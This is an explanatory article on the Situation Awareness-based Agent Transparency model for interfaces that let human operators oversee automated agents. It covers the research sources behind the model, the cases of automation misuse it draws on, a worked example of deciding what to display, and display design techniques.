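# The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) Model: Designing and Evaluating Interfaces That Show What an Agent Is Doing, Why, and What It Expects

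## What the SAT model says and where it came from

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is a framework for deciding what an interface should show people about an automated system they oversee. Six researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida published it in April 2014 and intended it for soldiers who supervise robots and planning software. It sorts the information into three levels: what the system is doing and intends to do, the reasoning behind that, and the outcomes it projects. In the model, an "agent" is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence, and the "operator" is the human who monitors it, directs it, or accepts and rejects its proposals.

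The SAT model comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and addresses a problem older than intelligent agents. Operators accept wrong advice from automated systems, reject correct advice, and lose track of what the systems are doing. Chen, Procci and colleagues introduced the model in the report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The report cites earlier studies in which operators doubted an agent because they could not tell what state it was in or why it acted as it did.

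### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite errors in using automation "misuse" and "disuse", terms that researchers still use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. When an agent gives advice, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

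The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a well-documented case of misuse. On 10 June 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to the antenna cable connection of the ship's GPS receiver, which came apart 52 minutes after departure (*Safety Recommendation*, 1997). The receiver fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. The autopilot could not detect the switch and stopped correcting for wind and current. The central console on the bridge went on displaying positions, now from dead reckoning, with no perceptible change. The only signs of trouble were a one-second alarm and some very small characters on the receiver's screen, in the chart room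 behind the bridge.

The officers had other evidence. The second officer never saw a buoy he was expecting, and lookouts reported a flashing red light and then blue and white water ahead, but he took no action. The chief officer had skipped confirming the identity of an earlier buoy because the console's display made it seem unnecessary. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation, poor training, defects in the bridge system's design and the second officer's failure to act on the cues as parts of the probable cause. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

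This kind of deference is called automation bias. It produces errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the operator follows the automation despite signs that it is wrong. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers made both. When Chen's group restated the model in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), they treated automation bias as a form of overtrust, which highly reliable systems, inexperience and heavy workload encourage.

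Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trusting automation beyond its capability (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trusting it less than its capability warrants (distrust) leads to disuse. Lee and See add that trust should also be specific to the function and the moment. The officers' confidence in the *Royal Majesty*'s console was reasonable as long as the GPS worked. It became misplaced when the source of the positions changed and the console gave them no reason to revise their trust.

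### The 2014 definition

Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as "the descriptive quality of an interface" that lets an operator understand an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process.

The 2014 definition makes transparency a property of the interface, whereas much discussion of transparent algorithms concerns whether the computation is simple enough to follow. Under this definition, an agent with very complicated internals can be transparent if its interface conveys the right facts, and a simple computation can have an opaque display. The bridge console of the *Royal Majesty* was opaque because nothing on it showed that dead reckoning, a technique every navigator learns, was in use.

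The definition judges transparency by how well the operator comprehends the information, rather than by how much the interface discloses. A screen full of accurate data is not transparent if nobody can take it in during a mission, and a screen may be transparent to an expert but opaque to a novice. Chen and colleagues expect workload, the mental effort a task demands, to rise as operators have more information to read and process, unless the design compensates.

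Of the four objects, intent is what the agent is trying to achieve, performance is how well it is doing or has done, future plans are what it will do next, and the reasoning process is how it arrived at those plans. An operator can know a lot about one and little about another. For example, a pilot may know exactly what an autopilot is doing now but have no idea what it will do at the next waypoint.

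### Three sources

The first source is Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, published in 1995. Endsley described situation awareness as a person's state of knowledge about a changing environment and divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. On the *Royal Majesty*, perception would have meant noticing the small characters that indicated dead reckoning. Comprehension would have meant realising that the displayed position no longer allowed for wind and current. Projection would have meant working out that an east-northeasterly wind was carrying the ship towards the shoals. Endsley's theory describes what an operator needs to know about the whole environment. Chen and colleagues focused on what the operator needs to know about the agent, and asked what an interface has to supply.

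Chen and colleagues took John Lee's "three Ps" (purpose, process and performance) from research on trust. In Lee and See's account, performance information describes what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process information describes how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and so the range of uses they intended. Chen and colleagues give the example of an unmanned vehicle whose purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Process covers whether its algorithm only watches an area or identifies threats within a certain distance. For performance, the operator should know that the vehicle is unreliable in some kinds of terrain but marks threats accurately with a laser pointer.

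Lee and See argue that trust with a single basis tends to be volatile. They say trust that comes only from watching an agent perform well is more fragile than trust that includes an understanding of its motives, which is a reason to convey more than a track record. In 2012, Lee recommended showing operators all three Ps and their history in a simplified form, such as an integrated graphic.

The third source, from computer science, is Rao and Georgeff's (1995) *BDI Agents*, which described agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the information the system holds about the likely state of its environment. Desires are its objectives and their priorities, which may conflict. Intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. The main example was an air traffic system then under test at Sydney airport. Its beliefs included wind conditions, which it had to infer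 from spot reports by some of the aircraft. Its desires might include landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and maximizing runway use, which might not all be possible at once.

Rao and Georgeff stored intentions separately because recomputing the best action after every small change takes too long, and conditions may change again in the meantime, but sticking to a plan regardless of events risks failure. An agent therefore needs a record of what it has committed to, which it reconsiders only when something significant happens. Separating the components also helps a human supervisor, because any of them can be faulty and each fault calls for a different correction. The agent may be working from an outdated wind report, ranking its goals badly, or following a plan that no longer fits the situation.

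### The three levels

SAT Level 1 is basic information about the agent: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. SAT Level 2 is the agent's reasoning and the constraints and affordances it considered. An affordance is a feature of the situation that makes an action possible or easier. SAT Level 3 is the agent's projections of consequences and of the likelihood of success or failure, along with how uncertain those projections are.

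Suppose an operator needs to send one of several unmanned vehicles to a target. The planning agent proposes vehicle B, although vehicle A is closer. At Level 1, the interface shows the goal, the proposal to send B, B's route and its remaining fuel. An operator who sees only this may well think the agent has made a mistake and send A instead. At Level 2, the interface shows that A lacks the sensor the task requires and that B's route avoids a no-fly zone. Level 3 adds that B should arrive in twelve minutes and will probably succeed, but that the estimate is uncertain because the latest weather report is several hours old. The operator can now judge whether twelve minutes is soon enough and whether to look for a newer report first.

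The SAT levels correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The 2018 restatement matches Level 1 to the operator's perception of what the agent is doing, Level 2 to comprehension, and Level 3 to projection. However, Endsley's levels build on one another to produce situation awareness, and a person has trouble comprehending a situation whose elements they have not perceived. The SAT levels are separate kinds of information, so an interface can display a forecast without the reasons for it. Chen and colleagues say that not all three levels may be necessary. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome (Levels 1 and 3) may be enough for a sufficiently informed decision. In the vehicle example, an operator with five seconds to decide might need only "send B, arrival in twelve minutes".

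Leaving out Level 2 does have a cost, and the 2018 paper contains a good illustration of it. An agent builds a plan around three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. If the interface shows the reasoning, the operator can tell the agent to drop that constraint and get a better plan. If it shows only the plan and its projected outcome, the plan may look perfectly acceptable, and nobody finds out that a better one was available. So the shortcut looks safest where the operator has only to accept or reject, and has no knowledge that the agent lacks. It also remains a conjecture. The experiments that the 2018 paper describes either stacked the levels cumulatively or varied the reasoning alone, and none of them tested Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2. (The same paper extends the model to a two-way version, in which the human also shares goals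 and reasoning with the agent.)

The levels are not cleanly separated. Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. They put purpose, process and current performance all under Level 1, although process, as Lee and See define it, sounds much more like Level 2. They also change the meaning of "purpose" from the reason designers built the system to the goal the agent is currently pursuing. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a study for the US nuclear industry, criticises the model for weak conceptual foundations and for ambiguity in its content and structure. The criticism of ambiguity seems fair, because two designers could follow the 2014 report faithfully and still put the same fact at different levels.

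### From transparency to better decisions

Chen and colleagues propose that a transparent interface improves performance by helping the operator calibrate trust in the agent. The interface makes the operator aware of how reliable the agent is and of other factors that bear on its advice. An operator who then trusts the agent to an appropriate degree uses it when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. They describe the possible results in terms from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise.

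| Agent's advice | Operator's response | Use of the agent | Trust | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Proper use | Calibrated | Hit |
| Correct | Overrides | Disuse | Distrust | Miss |
| Wrong | Overrides, adjusts correctly | Proper disuse | Calibrated | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides, adjusts incorrectly | Error | Error | Error |

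A "false alarm" in this scheme means that the operator accepted bad advice, not that a warning sounded. As the last row shows, an operator may recognize that the agent's plan is bad without knowing a good one, and replace it with another bad plan.

Chen and colleagues expect transparency to bring an operator's trust in line with the agent's reliability. Trust should end up low for an unreliable agent, moderate for a somewhat reliable one and high for a perfectly reliable one. They explicitly do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an interface that reveals an agent's unreliability should make the operator trust the agent less. Higher user trust in a new interface is therefore not enough to show that it works.

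In the 2018 restatement, however, the group argues that revealing uncertainty can increase trust in a less reliable system, because operators come to trust the agent to report its own limits. The two positions are compatible if an operator can lose confidence in a particular recommendation while gaining confidence in the agent's warnings about itself. A single rating of "trust in the agent" would not distinguish between these two kinds of trust.

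The chain from transparency through trust and reliance to performance can fail at several links. Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Skraaning and colleagues object that trust also depends on many things unrelated to disclosed information, and that designers expect transparency to have benefits that do not depend on trust. On that view, the chain is one of several routes from transparency to performance, and an interface might help people make better decisions without changing their trust.

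### Seeing into an agent and seeing through it

"Transparency" has a second, nearly opposite meaning in engineering. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, illustrate it with a remotely operated robot. If the connection has little delay, the feedback is good and the display is immersive, the operator perceives and handles the distant scene as though there were no machine in between. Engineers call this "seeing-through" transparency because the user does not notice the system. The SAT model concerns "seeing-into" transparency, where the interface deliberately shows what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Skraaning and colleagues would prefer to call seeing-into transparency "apparency", a term that Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978, but "transparency" remains the usual term.

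Boeing mounted larger engines on the 737 MAX, further forward and higher on the wing than on earlier 737s, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply and risk a stall. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The company presumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never need a pilot's intervention, so it left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 both crashed after faulty sensors sent MCAS false readings and the crews fought a system whose activity they could not see.

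Skraaning and colleagues, who analyse the accidents in these terms, think some automation can stay hidden. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to show drivers how it works. They also expect that exposing everything would overload operators. Boeing's automation was different because pilots might have to step in, and Boeing wrongly judged that they would not.

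High reliability doesn't justify hiding how a system works either. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe what human factors researchers call the automation conundrum: the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively on the rare occasions when intervention is needed. The SAT model is for agents that work well most of the time but still need a person to catch the exceptions.

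By 2022 the definition was in wider use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for US military applications, defines system transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system", a phrase from a 2003 book by Endsley and two co-authors, and adds Chen's four objects to that definition. In the merged definition the AI system enables comprehension, whereas Chen and colleagues treated transparency as a quality of the interface.

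The National Academies committee then divides transparency into two components. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability provides, in retrospect, the logic and factors behind an action or recommendation. The committee believes that in fast-moving operations people will rely mainly on the display to make decisions, while explanations will mostly improve their mental model for later use. SAT Level 2 has elements of both components, because it displays the agent's reasoning before the decision is made.

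The committee also points out that a system may be unable to detect that it has reached the limits of its competence, a difficulty the 2014 definition does not address. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver had detected that its satellite position was invalid, and a better console could have shown this on the bridge. But when an agent has no internal sign that it is failing, Level 3 cannot display one.

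## Deciding what information the operator needs at each level

The SAT model gives designers three levels of information but does not specify which items to show at each. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, built one of the first displays based on the model. They found the model effective for organising requirements but wrote that moving from theory to an actual design "is not an easy task". Part of the difficulty is that an agent can report many facts about itself, and nearly all of them fit one of the levels.

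Starting from the operator's decisions narrows the list:

1. List the decisions the operator has to make about the agent.
2. For each decision, ask what the agent is doing, why it is doing it, and what it expects to happen.
3. Write the answers as specific items under Levels 1, 2 and 3.
4. Strike every item that could not change any of the decisions.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent recommends one of two unmanned vehicles, an aerial drone or a ground rover, to search a quarry. It scores both on travel time, discoverability (how likely other people are to notice the vehicle on its way) and fuel, with lower scores being better. The commander has weighted these criteria 40, 40 and 20 percent respectively. The set-up follows a University of Western Australia task that Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) used in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*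 to study how people handle advice from an imperfect decision aid.

| Criterion | Weight | Drone | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time (minutes) | 40% | 30 | 45 |
| Discoverability (% chance that someone notices) | 40% | 55 | 45 |
| Fuel (% of tank) | 20% | 40 | 50 |
| Weighted total | | 42 | 46 |

The drone's total is 0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 55 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 + 22 + 8 = 42. Tree cover along the rover's route lowers the rover's discoverability from 60 to 45, and its total is 18 + 18 + 10 = 46. The agent recommends the drone, which has the lower total.

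The operator can accept the recommended drone, send the rover instead, or hold both back until conditions improve. To choose between the vehicles, the operator needs the recommendation, the alternative, and the reasons for preferring one to the other. To decide whether to wait, the operator also needs forecasts. If the operator could also recall a vehicle, they would need to know its position and progress after launch.

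Asking what, why and what next about these decisions produces the following content, in the words the operator would read.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: search the quarry. Priorities: travel time 40%, discoverability 40%, fuel 20%. Recommendation: send the drone. Alternative: the rover. Both vehicles are ready, and the map shows their routes. |
| 2 | The drone is better on travel time (30 against 45) and fuel (40 against 50). The rover is better on discoverability (45 against 55). Totals: drone 42, rover 46. Conditions in the calculation: tree cover on the rover's route, discoverability −15. |
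| 3 | The drone should arrive in 30 minutes (27 to 34, depending on wind) and use 40% of its fuel. The chance that someone notices it is 55%. The rover becomes the better choice if the drone takes more than 40 minutes. |

The last sentence of Level 3 follows from the scores. The drone leads because its total is 4 points lower, and each extra minute of travel adds 0.4 points, so the vehicles tie if the drone takes 40 minutes. The operator can use that figure to see how wrong the forecast would have to be before the recommendation changed.

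A first draft of the list would also have included the drone's altitude and the rover's top speed, since the agent has data on both. Altitude has no bearing on which vehicle to send, and the rover's speed matters only through its travel time, which is already listed. In the Western Australian task, the researchers put a mission statement on the screen for realism, although it had no bearing on the right answer. A working display would do better without it. Fuel stays on the list because step 4 considers the values an item could take as well as its current one. The current 40 percent is unremarkable, but at 95 percent the operator might well overrule the agent.

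Even relevant information does not always help. Chen and colleagues describe an air traffic control study by Bass and two co-authors in which showing uncertainty graphically was useful, but showing projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy.

In step 4, the designer has to go through the list a second time, assuming that the agent's recommendation is wrong. The line about tree cover is useful only when the agent makes a mistake, because if the agent has counted everything properly, the operator should accept the drone anyway.

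### When the agent overlooks the rain

Suppose that rain along the drone's route will slow it by 20 minutes. A symbol on the map shows where the rain is and how long the delay will be, but the agent has missed it. With the delay, the drone's total time is 20 + 22 + 8 = 50 minutes. The agent still recommends the drone, even though the rover, at 46 minutes, is the better choice.

The content of Levels 1, 2 and 3 stays exactly the same. Level 1 still shows the right goal and priorities, and the proposal to use the drone. Level 3 still shows a forecast arrival in 30 minutes, with a narrow range that makes the forecast look careful. Neither gives the operator reason to suspect a mistake. The mistake is visible at Level 2, which lists tree cover but not rain among the conditions in the calculation. An operator who compares that list with the map can catch it, and can then see from the 40-minute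 tipping point that a 20-minute delay is enough to reverse the choice. If the designer had dropped Level 2 to save reading time, nothing in the interface would directly show that the agent had left out the rain.

Tatasciore and colleagues deliberately included the same kind of error. Their decision aid, the Recommender, gave wrong advice on 20 percent of missions. When it missed a condition, the fuller version of the display lacked that condition's symbol and showed the original score unadjusted.

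The Recommender could also include a condition but miscalculate its effect. In the quarry example, it might add 5 minutes for rain instead of 20. The drone's total would then be 44 minutes, below the rover's 46, and the agent would still give the wrong advice. A list of conditions without their effects would include rain and look complete, so Level 2 has to give the size of each adjustment.

Some of the agent's mistakes don't change which option is best. If the rain slowed the drone by only 5 minutes and the agent missed it, the true totals would be 44 and 46, and the drone would still be the right choice. Tatasciore's team put harmless errors like this into 10 percent of the missions with correct advice, to discourage participants from rejecting the advice as soon as they spotted a fault. An operator who can see the weights, the scores and the tipping point can work out whether a fault changes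 the best choice.

### The Army's lists for two real projects

Chen and colleagues decided what information to show operators in two military projects. The Autonomous Squad Member was a small ground robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers on foot. IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) was planning software for one operator controlling many unmanned vehicles of different kinds. The operator called up a "play", a template for a common manoeuvre, or the system suggested one, and the software planned how to carry it out.

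| Level | Squad robot | IMPACT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current activity, goals, planned steps, progress through the mission | Goal of the play; each vehicle's role and route; its fuel, speed, altitude and time on station; maps, sensor feeds, weather, alerts and threats |
| 2 | Hazards and affordances on possible routes; information that the robot needs but lacks | Each vehicle's speed, agility, range, sensors, autonomous behaviours and communication delays; available resources; environmental constraints |
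| 3 | Trends so far, rate of resource use, predictions for the rest of the mission, uncertainty | Time to complete objectives, probability of success, reliability of the data behind the plan |

The lists differ mainly because the operators make different decisions. The squad robot chooses its own actions, and the soldier checks whether they match what the squad intended. If they do, the soldier only has to monitor. The IMPACT operator decides whether to use a plan that assigns particular vehicles to particular jobs, so Level 2 is mostly facts for comparing vehicles.

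Level 2 for the robot also includes missing information, which the IMPACT list does not. If the robot needs a steady signal to cross an area but has no data on signal strength there, an icon marks the gap, and the soldier may be able to supply the data. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a later version of the display that also showed what the robot perceived its human teammates to be doing. The robot takes the squad's state into account when it sets its priorities, so a soldier who sees that it has misread the squad may have found the cause of a bad decision.

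The IMPACT list badly needs step 4 because it includes agility, fuel consumption, range, sensors and expected communication drop-outs for every vehicle, which is far more than anyone can weigh up during a mission. Laboratory versions of the planner showed much less. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes two of them. One explained its recommendation in terms of speed, coverage, capabilities, the environment and how appropriate the vehicles were. The other gave the importance of time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, along with short statements such as "Hawk is the fastest UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle).

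Some placements in the IMPACT list are odd. When a vehicle loses contact, the operator should see where it lost contact, where it was going, where its programming now sends it, and where it will go once contact returns. Chen's group put all of this at Level 2, although most of it concerns the vehicle's state and plans, and the last item sounds like a projection.

### Assigning items to levels

In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance at both Level 2, with constraints, risk and trade-offs, and Level 3, with reliability and likelihood of error. They do not explain why, but a sensible reading is that the history serves a different purpose at each level. Designers can place it more easily if they ask whose performance it describes. "The drone completed nine of its last ten searches" is a reason for choosing the drone, so it belongs at Level 2. "The agent's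 predicted arrival times have been up to five minutes out" belongs at Level 3 because it qualifies a forecast.

Weights are also hard to assign to a level. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, treat them as Level 1, while the laboratory version of IMPACT that displayed weights presented them as part of the agent's reasoning. Both choices are defensible. In the 2024 study, each mission's weights were fixed in advance, so they were part of the goal. If an agent sets its own weights, they belong at Level 2, because the operator may want to dispute the agent's judgement.

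The squad robot's designers changed the level at which they showed hazards. In the display by Boyce and colleagues, Level 1 consisted of icons for perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Level 2 added zones of possible shelling, signal jamming or difficult terrain, and zones where conditions favoured the robot. In the later display, Level 1 included the robot's perception of its surroundings, and Level 2 was the top "motivator" behind its current action, such as time or resources. The later arrangement seems better, because a shelling zone on a map is something the robot had to consider but may not be the reason for a detour. However, the 2018 paper lists "the current highest influence on its reasoning" at Level 1 and the top motivator at Level 2, and it is hard to see how these differ.

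The SAT model places uncertainty at Level 3, but the later squad-robot display also showed uncertainty about what the robot currently perceived, which is Level 1 information. Icons marked hazards and events, and a wide, faint aura around an icon meant that the exact location of the hazard or event was uncertain.

Tatasciore and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about conditions, such as fog, from the agent's confidence that its advice is right. The operator can look for a hazard whose position is uncertain, or allow a margin for an uncertain travel time, but low confidence in the advice as a whole is a reason to recheck the entire calculation. With a single indicator marked "uncertainty", the operator would have to guess which response is needed, so each statement of uncertainty should appear beside the item it qualifies, whatever that item's level.

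The Western Australian group has divided very similar displays among the SAT levels in different ways. In the 2025 experiments, "low" transparency, which the researchers equate broadly with Level 1, showed how the aid had assessed the importance of each criterion. "High" transparency, broadly all three levels, added which vehicle was better on each criterion, the calculated scores, the conditions the aid had counted and the size of their effects. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared high transparency with a "medium" version, broadly Levels 1 and 2. The medium version included the weights, the better-or-poorer labels and the final scores but left out the conditions, which places the list of conditions in Level 3. The 2024 paper instead treats the aid's choice of conditions as Level 2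 and only their projected effects as Level 3.

So the level that reveals the overlooked rain depends on which scheme the designer follows. It is Level 2 in the quarry example and the 2024 paper, and Level 3 in the 2023 paper. An operator with the medium display could still catch the error, but only by adding the map's 20 minutes to the drone's original travel time and noticing that the agent's final score did not match.

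This ambiguity comes from the nature of the task as much as from loose definitions. When an agent chooses between plans by comparing forecasts, the forecasts are its reasons. "The drone should arrive in 30 minutes" is a projection, and it is also why the agent picked the drone. This overlap doesn't harm an operator who can see all the items, but the labels matter to a designer who wants to leave out a level. They also matter to anyone comparing experiments, since studies apply the levels differently, as van de Merwe and colleagues note. In both cases it is safer to name the items, for example by writing "adds the conditions the agent took into account and their effects" instead of "adds Level 3".

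### Content that fails to explain

An interface can include content at every level and still give the operator little useful information. One common fault is to restate the recommendation and present it as Level 2 reasoning. A statement such as "The drone is the most suitable vehicle" doesn't help the operator catch an error, because it would appear unchanged if the agent had missed the rain. The labels "better" and "poorer" have the same weakness on their own, because an aid that miscalculates a score may also mislabel the vehicles.

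One of the IMPACT statements that Bhaskara reproduces describes two vehicles as "good for searching where visibility may be obscured". This is closer to a reason, but an operator would still need to know what makes the vehicles good at this, such as a particular sensor, to judge whether they will work in current conditions. RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy, gave a better reason by adding "Dense Fog" after its recommendation.

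A fuller version of RoboLeader's message also gave the time of the report, such as "1 hour", but not what that time implied. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has cleared or that it has thickened. The 2018 paper calls the item ambiguous and potentially difficult to interpret, and in one experiment operators did worse with it than with the reason alone. An item like this should come with its implication, for example that the fog may have cleared and the original route may be usable again.

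Statements of uncertainty can also leave the operator with nothing to verify. One example, from an IMPACT study, is "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." A later study displayed the assumption behind the plan: "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly." An operator who has reason to think the man is hiding can act on that.

Chen and colleagues say that a transparent system must include accurate status information, so that operators can check the factors behind a plan against the known state of the system. In the Western Australian experiments, the map and a window of alerts showed every relevant condition and its exact effect, so a careful participant with the full display could always find the error. Operators outside the laboratory will often have less information. If the map and the agent use the same weather feed, and that feed has missed the rain, both will contain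 the same error and comparing them won't reveal it. For each important item, the designer should find out where the operator could get independent evidence, such as a camera view or a second weather service, and make it easy to access.

The hardest content to supply is what the agent failed to consider, since an agent cannot list a condition it has not detected. In the quarry example, the operator has to notice that something is absent, which is difficult under time pressure. The designer can make the gap easier to see by fixing the categories in advance and showing all of them for both routes, even when they are empty:

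| Route | Weather | Terrain | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rover | No effect | No effect | Discoverability −15 |

"Weather: no effect" on the drone's route contradicts the rain symbol on the map, so the operator can see that the agent may have missed the rain. Applying step 4 hastily would have removed cells like this one because they are usually empty. These cells also show when the agent is still counting a condition that no longer applies. The interface should distinguish "no effect" from "no data" so that the operator can tell whether the agent checked the weather and found no effect or had no weather report.

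A fixed list still cannot cover a category the designer never thought of, such as a crowd gathering near the quarry. The only safeguard then is the operator's own knowledge, which helps only if the list is short enough for the operator to notice what is missing.

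## Putting the information on the screen

The operator spends time reading every item on the screen for each decision, including the many where the agent is right and the item changes nothing. An extra item can even make performance worse. In an experiment in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, participants classified aircraft and defended their ship in a simulated naval task. Some had an extra display tool, CHEX, to help them notice changes. Those with CHEX did not classify aircraft significantly better, and hostile aircraft hit their ship more often. They also reported a heavier workload, perhaps because they had one more source of information to monitor.

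Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the operator's workload. The software can do calculations that operators would otherwise do in their heads, such as working out the chance of success, and the designer can combine related items in one graphic. The designer still has to decide whether to show each item as text or graphics, where to put it, and whether to keep it always visible.

### Format and placement

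Graphics are good for comparing quantities. In the quarry example, two bars would show at a glance that the drone is faster than the rover. Text is good for reasons and exceptions, so the 40-minute tipping point is easier to put in a sentence.

The Western Australian displays combine the two. Tatasciore and colleagues showed the criteria in a table, with taller rows for criteria that had more weight. Bar graphs beside the table showed the two vehicles' scores, with shorter bars being better. Each bar had symbols above it for the conditions the aid had counted, along with the amount each one added or subtracted. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* used the same layout and a reduced version that kept the bars and final scores but dropped the symbols.

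Putting information on the map saves the operator from looking back and forth, but the map soon becomes cluttered. A separate panel keeps the map clear, but the operator then has to connect the panel's information to the map. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, recommend a human factors textbook's principle that items the operator has to combine should be close together, or share a colour or a connecting line. By that principle, the agent's list of conditions belongs next to the map, since the operator has to compare the two.

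Showing information only on request saves space, but operators tend to ask only when they suspect a problem. When the agent misses the rain, its recommendation and forecast look normal, so the operator has no reason to open a menu of conditions. Anything that might provide the first sign of an error should therefore stay visible. Details that help the operator follow up a suspicion, such as the formula behind a score, can wait behind a click. Frost, Ruff and Behymer, in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, reached a similar conclusion about a task manager for unmanned vehicles. Their evaluation showed that operators needed important vehicle details at the top level of the display. (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested letting operators choose their own level of transparency.)

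An item can also start small and grow when it becomes relevant. In one design for unmanned aircraft, a thin line crosses the planned path where the aircraft will leave the range of its emergency landing site. As the aircraft approaches that point, the line grows, and labels appear that explain the problem and recommend another site.

### Ecological interface design

That design comes from *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems* (2014), by Kilgore and Voshell of Charles River Analytics. They used ecological interface design, a method that Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed for complex systems such as power plants. Designers draw a system's limits and relationships so that operators can see them instead of working them out. The word "ecological" comes from a theory that animals directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. For example, a walker can see that a stream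 is narrow enough to step across without measuring it. Operators can't see a vehicle's fuel margin or the quality of its sensors in this way, so designers have to give them a visible form.

Designers start by mapping how the parts of the system affect its goals. For example, engine speed, altitude, wind and the length of a flight leg all affect fuel consumption, which limits how long an aircraft can stay at its destination. An ecological display shows these facts together, whereas conventional displays often scatter them across a map, a timeline and a status page.

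Kilgore and Voshell apply this to a planner that sends a distant vehicle to a target when others are much closer. A map can show the reason for a detour around a threat, but not the reasons for this choice, which are speed and equipment. On a conventional display, the operator clicks on each vehicle and compares the specifications from memory. In the ecological version, a larger icon means the vehicle can reach the target sooner, and a more opaque icon means its sensors suit the task better. The operator can compare the whole fleet at once, and the best candidates appear large and solid.

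The fuel display is a block of small squares that represents the full tank. For example, the block might have 20 squares, each worth 5 percent, with 16 filled. A red line marks the minimum reserve at 4 squares. The planned mission needs 8 squares, which leaves 8 in reserve. The agent then proposes an extra task that needs 5 more. Only 3 squares would remain, one short of the minimum, so one square turns red. The display is linked to the mission plan, so if the operator changes the altitude or speed of a leg, the squares change too and show whether this saves enough fuel to make the extra task safe.

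Icons like these can also make an agent's mistakes more convincing. If the planner misses the rain in the quarry example and the display sizes the icons by the planner's estimates, the drone's icon stays large and the wrong choice looks clearly right. To catch the mistake, the operator would still need the list of conditions, or an icon size calculated from a separate weather source. Size is also a poor guide to exact values. An operator can see that the drone will arrive before the rover, but not that the drone could be delayed by ten minutes before the choice changes.

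Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which ecological displays helped operators understand and predict what agents would do. Cha and colleagues describe an ecological display for a petrochemical plant. Operators performed better and diagnosed faults better with it than with the existing display. Kilgore and Voshell had not yet formally evaluated their own designs when they published them. Graphics can be less intuitive than their designers think. *Augmented Visual Feedback* tested an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The aid consisted of two circles, a red polygon and an arrow, but some of the engineering students who used it misunderstood it.

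### The squad robot and IMPACT displays

Soldiers had to be able to read the display for the Army's squad robot at a glance, possibly under fire. Boyce and colleagues tested a display that spread the information out. Green, yellow or red boxes showed the condition of the robot's systems, coloured rings on the map marked hazards and favourable areas, and other boxes at the top right showed the projected losses.

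The later version gathered the main points into an "at a glance" panel in the upper left corner. Selkowitz, Larios and colleagues (2017), in *Displaying Information To Support Transparency For Autonomous Platforms*, describe the techniques behind the robot's displays, including ecological design, integrated displays and pre-attentive cues, which are features such as colour and size that people notice before they deliberately look. The panel had icons for the robot's current plan, its main motivator and the predicted outcome. Red squares beside the outcome showed how much of a resource the robot would use. A solid square meant a certain loss and a faint one a possible loss, so a battery symbol with one of each meant the robot would lose one level of energy and might lose a second.

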